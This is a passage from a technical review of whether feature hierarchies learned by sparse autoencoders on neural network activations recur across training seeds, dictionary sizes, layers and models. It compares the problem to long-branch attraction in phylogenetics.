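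*Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods will be Positively Misleading* (Felsenstein, 1978) showed that some tree-building methods can fail to reach the true tree however much data they use. Parsimony, for example, chooses the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. It fails when the same change happens independently in separate lineages more often than informative changes happen once.

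Suppose the true tree pairs species A with B and C with D, and each character has two states. A character changes with probability 0.4 on each of the long branches to A and C, and 0.1 on each of the other three branches. A and C will often reach the same state independently. With four species, parsimony chooses the pairing that the most characters support.

| Pairing | Characters that favour it |
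|---|---|
| A with B, C with D (true) | 6.8% |
| A with C, B with D | 12.4% |
| A with D, B with C | 5.2% |

Among 1,000 characters, about 124 would favour the wrong pairing of A with C, and 68 would favour the true pairing. Nearly every bootstrap sample would return the wrong tree, and adding characters would bring that tree's support even closer to 100%. Biologists call this error long-branch attraction.

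Efron, Halloran and Holmes, in *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees*, defend Felsenstein's bootstrap against the charge of bias, though they also offer a correction. The bootstrap measures error from limited data, but not systematic error, which comes from the method and affects every resample alike. As *Can quartet analyses combining maximum likelihood estimation and Hennigian logic* points out, systematic error matters more as data sets grow, because random error shrinks and systematic error does not.

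*Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* (Kolaczkowski and Thornton, 2009) found that Bayesian inference, a more sophisticated method, also favours trees that group long branches, even when it uses the correct model of evolution. In one real case, Goremykin and colleagues had favoured a tree whose first split separates the grasses from all other flowering plants. *Long branch attraction, taxon sampling, and the earliest angiosperms* concludes that this arrangement is an artefact of two long branches, one leading to the grasses and the other to the flowering plants as a whole.

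Changing a dictionary's seed is like drawing a new bootstrap sample, in that both change something random and keep the method the same. Changing the seed varies even less, because most of the studies in the previous section used the same training data in every run.

### An edge that every run misses

Absorption is the clearest candidate for a systematic error in SAE feature trees. Dorrell, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the features of any optimal dictionary must satisfy when the loss combines squared reconstruction error with a penalty on the sum of activations. For a parent $p$ and a child $c$, one condition is

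$$-\cos\theta \in \text{hull}\left\{\frac{z_c(x)}{\bar z_c} - 1 \;:\; z_p(x) = 0\right\}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, $z_p(x)$ and $z_c(x)$ are the activations on input $x$, and $\bar z_c$ is the child's average activation over all inputs. The hull of a set of numbers is the range from smallest to largest. If the child never fires without its parent, $z_c(x)$ is zero on every input in the set. The range then shrinks to the single value −1, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1. A strict parent and child can therefore both belong to an optimal dictionary only if they have the same direction, which would make them one feature.

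For example, suppose that 20% of passages are about animals and a quarter of those are about dogs. The network represents an animal with a direction $a$ and adds a direction $d$, at right angles to $a$, when the animal is a dog. Two dictionaries reconstruct these passages perfectly.

| | Hierarchical dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | "animal", direction $a$ | "animal except dog", direction $a$ |
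| Second feature | "dog", direction $d$ | "dog", direction $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Sum of activations on a dog passage | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average sum over all passages | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Coverage of "dog" by the first feature | 1 | 0 |

The absorbed dictionary has the lower loss under every seed. Suppose five runs all learn it, and the features for cats, horses and sheep escape absorption. The true tree has four edges, which place dogs, cats, horses and sheep under animals. All five runs find the edges for cats, horses and sheep but leave dogs outside. Edge recurrence is 100%, and a consensus tree would give full support to the same incorrect grouping.

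The recurrence score cannot detect the missing edge because it counts only edges present in the first run. Null baselines don't help either, since they don't measure structure that every run has missed. The learned directions do retain some evidence of the error. In the idealised setting, the "dog" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with "animal except dog", although the two features never fire together. Two absorbed siblings, such as "dog" and "cat", would have a cosine of only 0.5. Searching for features that have similar directions but never fire together might therefore find some of the lost edges, but lost edges and sibling pairs are unlikely to differ so clearly in real features.

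Parent directions can also be consistently wrong. If a dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for labradors, Dorrell's conditions force part of the labrador direction into the "dog" feature, however different the two directions are. The same shift would occur in every run, so the matched "dog" features could be nearly identical and all equally distorted.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a standard SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active features, or about 14 million pairs, on English web text similar to its training data. The same SAE produced violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and these tended to be hierarchical. On French Wikipedia, for example, a feature for French loanwords was active whenever a grammatical feature for words like "as" was. That pair had not violated the condition on English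 text, so whether two features look like parent and child can depend on the inputs.

The result on English text shows that training had left no strict parent-child pairs among these features. It is weaker evidence about looser pairs, because the condition is easy to meet. A child that fires on 1% of inputs with a strength of 5 has an average activation of 0.05. If its direction is orthogonal to its parent's, a single activation of 0.05 without the parent is enough to meet the condition. An optimal dictionary can therefore contain edges with a coverage of 0.99. The theory also ignores the encoder, and its penalty is not the one TopK SAEs use, though absorption also reduces the number of active features.

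### Archetypal SAEs and shared starting points

Runs can also agree because they began in the same place. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs as a cure for instability between seeds. An ordinary SAE can learn any directions. An archetypal SAE has to build each direction as a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres that k-means finds in the network's activations:

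$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The rows of $C$ are the reference points, and each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The term $\Lambda$ lets each direction move a limited distance from its average. Fel and colleagues reported more stable dictionaries at the end of training and attributed the stability to the constraint.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces the stability to another part of the design, the initialization. The reference implementation starts each feature at one reference point and uses the same points in every run, so the decoder directions of two runs are identical before training begins. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random directions.

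Brzozowski and Chung separated the two influences by removing the constraint from archetypal SAEs and, independently, by starting ordinary TopK SAEs from the same k-means centres. They used image representations from DINOv2 and activations from Pythia-160M. The distances below are one minus the cosine, averaged over the best one-to-one matching, so lower means closer agreement. $R^2$ is the explained variance.

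| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 $R^2$ | Pythia distance | Pythia $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint removed | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary, started from the same centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The last two rows match exactly because they describe the same model implemented in two ways. Without its constraint, an archetypal SAE is an ordinary SAE with a particular starting point. The full archetypal SAE is a more informative comparison. It was less stable than either and reconstructed the activations less well.

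A second experiment gave archetypal SAEs different random starts and tracked the distance between runs during training, this time measured from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run. The distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. The constraint slowed convergence but did not prevent it. Brzozowski and Chung call this kind of convergence from different starting points "stabilization", and they argue that only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

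They also criticise the similarity measure. Activations often lie far from zero in one common direction, which makes any two k-means centres look alike. The average cosine similarity between centres was 0.362 for Pythia and 0.298 for DINOv2, and it fell to about zero after they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues describe standardising the data, which would remove the offset, but the public code does not. The table uses results from centred activations, so the finding about starting points does not depend on this criticism.

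Brzozowski and Chung's experiments are narrow. Their DINOv2 data came from one class of images, rabbits, and their language data came from one layer of one small model. They also did not search for better training settings. Starting from k-means may not be an unfair advantage, because if k-means found the same centres from new seeds and new samples, the data would have determined the starting point too. But the language experiment on convergence used 4,096 centres, far beyond the range in which von Luxburg expects k-means stability results to hold. A fair test would rerun k-means for every seed.

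A recurrence test for feature trees should measure the distance between dictionaries before training as well as after it, because two runs that start with the same directions could easily end with the same edges, whatever the data contain.

### Consistency and planted features

The best evidence that recurrence does track the truth comes from artificial data. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, extend their earlier case for consistency and test the score they propose, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with directions $a_i$ and $b_j$, it is

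$$\text{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert},$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings and $n$ is the number of matched pairs. If $B$ holds the planted directions instead of a second learned dictionary, the same formula measures recovery of the truth, and the score is called GT-MCC.

Song and colleagues planted 16 random directions in an eight-dimensional space and generated 50,000 data points, each a combination of three of them. They trained SAEs of the correct size from five seeds. TopK SAEs recovered the planted directions with a GT-MCC of 0.97, while SAEs with an activation penalty scored 0.63. In both cases, PW-MCC, which measures agreement between runs, followed GT-MCC throughout training and ended close to it. Ranking the two designs by PW-MCC alone would have given the correct order.

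However, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would already score about 0.6 under this formula, so the lower score may mean that the penalised SAEs recovered almost nothing. The two scores may also agree partly because they share this chance baseline.

When the dictionary was the wrong size, the scores separated:

| Planted features | Dictionary size | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
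| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When each run had twice as many features as it needed, it recovered the planted directions well, but different runs represented them with different features. PW-MCC was lower than GT-MCC in both settings, and Song and colleagues describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on recovery.

This bound may not hold for hierarchical data, because the planted features in these experiments have no parent-child links. In a more realistic version, Song and colleagues grouped the features into clusters, some much more common than others, and drew each data point from one cluster. The clusters resemble subjects such as music, but no feature represents the subject itself, so there is no parent for training to absorb.

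In the dog example, by contrast, the planted directions are $a$ and $d$, and every run learns $a$ and $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$. PW-MCC is then 1 but GT-MCC is only 0.85, so agreement between runs overstates recovery. Even 0.85 overstates how well the tree is recovered, since the example's only edge is missing. The Hierarchical SAE's result on Shen and colleagues' planted data also showed that high node recovery does not guarantee the edges.

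The clustered experiment also shows how a whole branch could be missing from every run. With ten clusters of 80 planted features and a dictionary of 80 features, common clusters received more than their share of the dictionary. The formula that Song and colleagues fitted gives about 36 learned features to the most common cluster and fewer than two to the rarest. Whatever the seed, a tree trained on such data would describe common subjects in detail and rare ones hardly at all.

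To measure how well recurrence predicts whether an edge is correct, researchers could train several SAEs from independent initializations on data with a planted tree. They would then record how often each edge recurs and whether it is in the planted tree. For the test to be informative, that tree would need strict and loose parent-child links, common and rare branches, and some features with no parent. Song and colleagues themselves warn that consistent features can still give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

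### What a pass and a failure each justify

A tree that recurs above its baseline from independent starting points is unlikely to be an accident of initialisation, but it can still contain systematic errors, which also recur. Suppose a tree has 1,000 edges, of which 500 are correct, 200 are systematic errors and 300 are accidents of one run. If correct edges and systematic errors each recur 80% of the time and accidents 1%, a second run would reproduce 400 correct edges, 160 systematic errors and 3 accidents. Keeping only the edges that recur would raise the correct share from 50% to 71%. Further seeds could remove the last three accidents, but the share would stay at about 71% because correct edges and systematic errors recur at the same rate.

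Recurrence therefore justifies more confidence in an edge's presence than in its absence. If "animal" never appears above "dog" in 20 runs, absorption is a plausible explanation each time, so a researcher should not conclude that the network represents dogs separately from animals. Testing for absorption requires a different method rather than more seeds. Biologists who suspect long-branch attraction also change their method. *Suppression of long-branch attraction artefacts in the animal phylogeny*, for instance, uses a different model of how sequences evolve.

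A researcher should not report an edge from one run as a finding if it fails to recur in others. But that failure is weak evidence that the network lacks the hierarchy, because correct features can also fail to recur. In Song and colleagues' oversized dictionaries, recovery was 0.95 while agreement between runs was only 0.77. If a tree fails to recur in a large dictionary, it is worth training a smaller dictionary from several seeds before rejecting the tree.

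## Agreement across dictionary sizes and layers

Researchers disagree about how many features a smaller dictionary should share with a larger one. If the network has a fixed set of features, a larger dictionary should keep the ones that a smaller dictionary found and add others. Otherwise, dictionaries of different sizes divide up the activations differently, and the edges of a feature tree depend on the dictionary size.

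### The case against a fixed set

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described one of the first cases of feature splitting. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of dictionary size systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

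Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, the feature supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the reconstruction now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified features by their highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary, with a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

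Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, so small dictionaries are incomplete. One of the added features fired on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest feature in the smallest dictionary was only about 0.3. Random variation between runs probably explains few of the missing counterparts, because 94% of features had a counterpart when the two dictionaries were the same size.

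Other features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they add no information. This is worse for a feature tree than ordinary splitting, because the "blue" and "square" features have both disappeared, leaving "blue square" without a parent.

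To measure how common such compositions are, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The components also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain.

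The decompositions explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. A mixed direction is also weak evidence against a feature, because a child's direction can contain some of its parent's without changing when either one fires (by the identity in the section on comparing trees). "Einstein" could be a good child of "scientist" and still decompose in this way.

### A theory of atomic features

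Peng and colleagues defend the opposite view, that a fixed set of features exists and that larger dictionaries recover more and more of it. Their postulate is that the network's vector for an input $x$ is

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i,$$

where the $a_i$ are $M$ fixed directions, which they call atoms, and at most $K$ of the activations $z_i(x)$ are above zero. The directions must also be far enough from overlapping that two different sparse combinations never give the same vector.

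Theorem 1 also assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with activations that vary freely. Under its assumptions, any dictionary that reproduces the vectors exactly needs at least $K$ active features, and one with fewer than $M$ features needs at least $2K$. A dictionary that matches the atoms in both size and sparsity must be the atoms themselves. The coloured shapes do not contradict the theorem, because they break the assumption that every combination occurs. Only nine of the 15 possible pairs of their six features occur; for example, no shape is both red and blue. A strict hierarchy also breaks this assumption, as it did the similar condition in Song and colleagues' theorem.

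Theorem 2 concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold all the atoms. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most frequent. A dictionary of size $m$ then recovers the direction and activation pattern of every atom for which

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. The theorem assumes that the SAE may use exactly $K$ active features and gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It also assumes that no atom depends too closely on another, so each one must be active without the other on some minimum share of its inputs.

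The proof identifies an atom's direction by intersecting spaces. If a dictionary reconstructs all mixtures of some $K$ atoms well, then some $K$ of its features must span nearly the same space as those atoms. Two groups of atoms that share only "music" span spaces that meet only along the direction of "music", so the spaces spanned by the corresponding groups of learned features must meet along nearly the same direction.

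The guarantee is weak. If eight atoms are active on each input, and the 4,096 most frequent account for 7.9 of them on average, then $T(4096)$ is 0.1. Even if $C$ were 1, the theorem would then cover only atoms active on at least a tenth of all inputs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and their simulated SAEs recovered a much larger fraction than it guarantees.

Theorem 3 extends the result to hierarchies made of families with one parent and two children. Whenever a family is active, so are its parent and exactly one child. If "music" is the parent and "jazz" is a child, every input that contains "jazz" also contains "music", so intersecting the groups that contain "jazz" leaves a plane instead of a line. The theorem therefore guarantees that a large enough dictionary has one feature that fires with the parent and one for each child, but it doesn't guarantee the directions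 of those features.

This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a strict parent and child with different directions, but the two results use different losses. Dorrell's loss penalizes every unit of activation, so merging a parent into its child reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues allow $K$ active features without penalty, so merging has no benefit, and it worsens the reconstruction whenever the child is more active than the parent. If the SAE is allowed fewer than $K$ active features, the pressure to merge returns. Nobody knows $K$ for a real network, so the theorem does not identify a safe sparsity setting.

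### How many features persist

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, with nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. The number of active features, $k$, was 32 for the four smallest dictionaries, 64 for the next three and 128 for the two largest.

A feature counts as persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary. In the dictionary of 4,096 features, 72.6% of features persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron when matched by direction, compared with 59.7% and 66.4% when matched by activation. These shares are far higher than the theorem guarantees, so they support the general idea of a growing shared set more than they test the bound.

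At the larger sizes, activation frequency predicted persistence well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82 for Gemini dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features and 0.82 to 0.92 for Nemotron. Large dictionaries also kept about as many broad features as small ones and added a long tail of narrow ones, whereas k-means clusters became smaller as their number grew. A larger dictionary therefore does more than divide the same material more finely, and it could still contain broad parent features.

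The persistence figures need a comparison because even dictionaries of the same size differ. Peng and colleagues retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries from another seed and, separately, with $k$ raised to 128.

| Gemini dictionary | Match at same size, other seed | Match at same size, $k$ = 128 | Persistent, original $k$ | Persistent, $k$ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 ($k$ = 32) | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
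| 4,096 ($k$ = 32) | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 ($k$ = 64) | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

Of the directions in the 32,768-feature dictionary, 48.5% persisted in both larger dictionaries, and only 54.5% reappeared when the seed alone changed. Variation between seeds therefore explains most of the loss across sizes. Size matters much more at 512 features. Fewer directions also matched when only $k$ changed than when only the seed changed, especially in the two smaller dictionaries.

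The last column is hard to interpret because only the smaller dictionary was retrained with $k$ = 128, and several of the larger dictionaries still had $k$ = 64 or less. In the bottom row, both larger dictionaries also used 128, so $k$ was constant. Retraining the smaller dictionary lowered persistence in that row for Gemini but raised it slightly for Nemotron, from 38.9% to 41.5%, so equal sparsity settings do not reliably increase node recurrence.

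These results may not carry over to the layers inside a language model, which Peng and colleagues say should be tested next. Leask and colleagues studied such a layer, but they kept sparsity almost constant. Their GPT-2 dictionaries had between 35 and 44 active features on average while dictionary size grew 128-fold. If the largest of them needed more active features than that, the theory would predict the mixed directions that Leask and colleagues found.

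### Parents that vanish and return

To test Theorem 3, Peng and colleagues looked for features matching three human hierarchies: the first one or two letters of English words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the single feature and threshold that best identified it in half of the data, then calculated the F1 score on the other half. F1 falls if the feature misses members of the category or fires on non-members. At every level of all three hierarchies, average recovery was highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features. The number of parent-child pairs in which both categories were recovered also rose with dictionary size.

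This measures recovery of human categories, and recovering two categories does not establish an edge between them. The city test is the clearest example. Its inputs were the questions "what country is [city] in" for countries and "what continent is [city] in" for continents, because no dictionary reliably detected continents from the city names alone. A feature for Europe could pass on the continent questions without ever firing on the country questions, in which case it would not cover the feature for France.

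Some parents disappeared at middle dictionary sizes and reappeared at larger ones. The table shows the share of words on which the selected Gemini features fired, for four of the two-letter prefixes under "a".

| Dictionary | Feature | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 ($k$ = 32) | Broad "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 ($k$ = 32) | Broad "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
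| 2,048 ($k$ = 32) | Separate feature for the prefix | – | 87% | 89% | 78% |
| 131,072 ($k$ = 128) | Broad "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 ($k$ = 128) | Separate feature for the prefix | 87% | 75% | 80% | 77% |

With 2,048 features, the "a" feature had lost most of the words that the narrower features covered, an effect called absorption. Each narrower feature's direction contained part of the parent "a" feature's direction. For example, the "ab" feature's direction was roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction.

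Peng and colleagues explain the sequence with a family of three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog". With room for one feature, the SAE learns a blend that fires on both animals. With room for two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

But in their worked example, the two-feature dictionary already reconstructs every input perfectly with fewer active features, so adding a third wouldn't help. Bringing back the parent feature would be useful only if the strengths vary. Suppose an input contains "pet" at strength 3 and "cat" at strength 1, with the two directions at right angles. The blended feature adds both in equal amounts, so its best reconstruction has 2 of each. This leaves a squared error of 2, compared with the input's squared length of 10, and a separate "pet" feature would remove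 that error.

A simpler explanation for the returning parents is that $k$ rose from 32 to 128 over the same range of dictionary sizes. When Peng and colleagues also used $k$ = 128 for the small dictionaries, the dip disappeared, and they conclude that over-restricted sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. This control tested only five sizes and omitted 2,048, so there could still be a dip at a middle size, but there is little evidence that size alone makes a parent disappear and return.

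### The extracted hierarchy

Peng and colleagues also drew edges without human labels. They compared when features in the largest Gemini dictionary fired across the whole corpus. A feature counted as active above 0.05, and a pair had to fire together on at least 100 texts. The parent had to fire more often than the child, and the child could cover at most half of the parent's activations. Together with the coverage rules described earlier, these criteria produced the 114,762 parent-child pairs, including those on the path from music through jazz to John Coltrane.

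Nobody has reported a recurrence test of these pairs. The pairs come from one dictionary trained from one seed, and Peng and colleagues do not describe repeating the extraction on another. They displayed 64 of the edges, from branches they had chosen for being interpretable. The persistence results concern nodes, so they don't test whether the pairs recur. The extraction could be repeated on the Gemini dictionary with 65,536 features, which has the same $k$, and on the largest dictionary retrained from a new seed.

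Some of the pairs are probably false. The cut-off of 0.05 should remove many of the faint parent activations that led to false pairs under the coverage rule in *Tree SAE*. The fivefold rule protects less against very frequent parents, since a meaningless feature active on 20% of texts would still barely satisfy it for any child with perfect coverage.

### Comparing trees of different sizes

The prefix example shows how an edge can fail at one dictionary size and hold at another. In the dictionary of 2,048 features, "a" fired on 24% of the "ab" words and the "ab" feature on 87%, so "a" covered at most 27% of the "ab" feature's activations on those words. In the largest dictionary, the two features fired on 95% and 75%, so coverage was at least 93%. Any coverage threshold between those values would reject the edge in the first dictionary and accept it in the second.

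These two dictionaries differ in both size and $k$, and the evidence suggests that $k$ explains the failure of recurrence. A researcher who compared only these two would record it as a failure across sizes. Researchers comparing sizes should therefore hold $k$, the number of active features, constant or train dictionaries of each size at several values of $k$. The second option is more informative because no single value of $k$ is known to be right. If an edge holds at every size when $k$ is at least 100 and fails below that, low $k$ plausibly explains the failures. An edge that appears at only one size and one value of $k$ is probably an artefact.

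Peng and colleagues mention one way to narrow the choice, taken from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. A badly set $k$ makes the directions of related features overlap, so low overlap suggests a good setting. Among the features selected for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 in the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 features to 0.008 in the largest, though $k$ again changed along with size.

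Matching by direction would add errors because it can miss child features. In simulations with planted families of one parent and two children, between 92% and 99% of features in SAEs with the correct $k$ persisted across dictionary sizes when matched by activation pattern. When matched by direction, only 61.5% of the features in the smallest dictionary persisted, rising to 91.8% in the largest one tested.

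The comparison should also start from the smaller dictionary. If it started from 131,072 features and looked for partners among 4,096, at most about 3% of the features could find a match. The more lenient score that counts ancestors suits this comparison, because the larger dictionary is likely to contain more intermediate features.

If parents can return at larger sizes, someone could always defend a failed edge by arguing that a still larger dictionary would recover it. To rule this out, a study has to fix its range of sizes and sparsity settings before drawing the edges, and treat an edge that holds nowhere in that range as unsupported.

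### Matching features between layers

Changing the layer raises a different problem, because different layers of a network are expected to do different things. According to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), features in early layers tend to be low-level, such as those for words starting with certain letters, while later ones are more abstract. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) predicts highly abstract features in the middle layers.

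Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, developed a method called SAE Match that pairs features from different layers without running any text through the model. It looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that makes the parameters of the two SAEs as similar as possible. For the decoder directions $d_i$ of layer $A$ and $d'_j$ of layer $B$, the quantity to minimise is

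$$\sum_i \lVert \theta_i d_i - \theta'_{\pi(i)} d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2.$$

The factors $\theta$ are the activation thresholds that these SAEs learn for each feature. The model's activation vectors grow longer with depth and the thresholds grow with them, so multiplying by $\theta$ scales each direction to match its layer.

The method matched features across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and a language model judged whether the descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. Similarity declined gradually as the layers got further apart but remained substantial for about five layers. Before the tenth layer, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning. Chaining matches from one layer to the next worked over short distances, but over longer ones the results diverged from those of direct matching.

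Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame sparsity for the poor results in early layers. The dictionaries for the first six layers had between 59 and 141 active features on average, with large jumps from one layer to the next. Choosing dictionaries with more even sparsity improved the matches. Sparsity cannot be the whole explanation, because it was already steady from the sixth layer on. They also suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

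This method gives every feature a partner, even one that first appears in the later layer, so only a large distance between partners indicates that no real match exists. Other methods allow a feature to have several connections. One, described in *Analyze Feature Flow*, multiplies the decoder directions of one layer by the encoder directions of another. An entry in the resulting table is large when a feature in one layer writes in the direction that a feature in the other reads. The paper calls such connected features ancestors, but this ancestry is computational. A layer-5 feature for names may contribute to a layer-15 feature for "John Coltrane" without being its parent in either layer's tree.

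### Why neighbouring layers are weak replicates

SAEs for language models usually read the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. *MoRFI* (2026) writes the update in two steps:

$$b^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1})), \qquad h^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(b^{\ell})).$$

The vector $h^{\ell}$ after layer $\ell$ is the sum of $h^{\ell-1}$ and the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP parts. Information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. If a layer's total addition were 30% as long as $h^{\ell-1}$ and at right angles to it, $h^{\ell-1}$ and $h^{\ell}$ would still have a cosine of 0.96. Two SAEs trained on such similar data should learn similar features, and the edges between those features would recur largely because the second SAE was trained on nearly the same vectors.

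An experiment by Balagansky and colleagues shows how little can change from one layer to the next. They skipped a layer and filled the gap by translating the previous layer's features into their matches. From the tenth layer on, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But passing on the previous layer's reconstruction without matching any features worked about as well.

A tree that recurs in layers 12, 13 and 14 therefore has much less support than three independent results would provide. If features in Gemma 2 2B typically last for about five layers, its 26 layers offer perhaps five separate tests. Agreement between distant layers is stronger evidence, though some of it may still come from information that the residual stream has carried unchanged. Researchers could reduce this overlap by training SAEs on what each layer's MLP adds, since the MLP doesn't copy the stream's existing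 contents into its output.

### Trees that change with depth

Disagreement between distant layers is equally hard to interpret. An early layer might represent "Coltrane" mainly as a capitalised surname, while a later one might combine it with the surrounding text and place it under jazz. The feature could match across the two layers but have a different parent in each. Edge recurrence would then be low, even though each tree could correctly describe its own layer.

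Researchers need at least two dictionary seeds at each layer to separate such changes from errors. Suppose trees from different seeds share 60% of their edges at layer 8 and also at layer 20, while trees from the two layers share only 20%. Seed noise cannot explain the drop, so something differs between the layers. If trees from different seeds at layer 20 shared only 25% of their edges, the 20% overlap between layers would be almost no evidence of a change with depth. Tests of matched features in DINOv2 suggest that agreement between seeds can vary with depth, so researchers need to measure it separately at each layer.

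A difference between layers could appear in every seed and still come from the SAEs. Uneven sparsity would make parents disappear in one layer and survive in another, just as it does across dictionary sizes. The Gemma Scope dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues used had 141 active features at the third layer and 59 at the fourth, so a tree might change between those layers only because of the difference in sparsity.

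## Agreement across separately trained models

Unlike neighbouring layers, separately trained networks don't pass vectors to each other, so a branch that recurs in both must have another source, such as similar training data or the subject matter itself. Researchers can make the comparison progressively more demanding by retraining the same architecture from another seed, then comparing models of different sizes in the same family, models from different developers, and networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images.

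### New model seeds and new sizes

Retraining from a new seed is the mildest of these changes, but there is little evidence about its effect. In *PhysSAE*, an average property of the features stayed stable across model seeds, which does not show whether particular features or edges reappeared. Cross-model work on language models mostly uses released models, usually with one training run each. So when two model families differ on an edge, it is unclear how much two training runs of a single model would have differed.

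*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) provides more evidence on size. Kim, Mun and Han built a shared space from four language models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each model has a pair of linear maps, called adapters, that carry its activations into the space and back. They then froze the space and fitted adapters for ten more models, most of them other sizes from the same families. To test the fit, they took a text's vector from one model and found the nearest of another model's vectors for 3,600 texts. For all ten, the nearest vector belonged to the same text at least 99.9% of the time.

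Models of different sizes thus distinguish the same texts, but this does not show that they contain the same features. The adapters also recovered only 59% of the variance in the activations of Qwen3-14B, compared with 98% for Qwen3-1.7B, probably because the shared space has too few dimensions for the larger model.

### One dictionary for each model

Researchers can compare features across model families by training a dictionary for each model and then matching the features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this as a control for a different method, using four small base models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

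The four models split text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers therefore extended a window in each model's token sequence until all four windows contained the same text, then recorded each model's activation at the end of its window. In 93% of cases, each window needed only one token.

They then paired each feature with the feature in another model's dictionary whose activations correlated best with its own. Several features could share a partner, so the scores are upper limits for one-to-one matching. The table gives medians, including those for a shared dictionary.

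| What is compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Single entries of two models' activation vectors, best match | 0.14 |
| Features from separate dictionaries for two models, best match | 0.45 |
| Features from two dictionary seeds on the same model, best match | 0.77 |
| Features of a shared dictionary, each model selecting alone | 0.79 |
| Features of a shared dictionary, all models selecting together | 0.90 |

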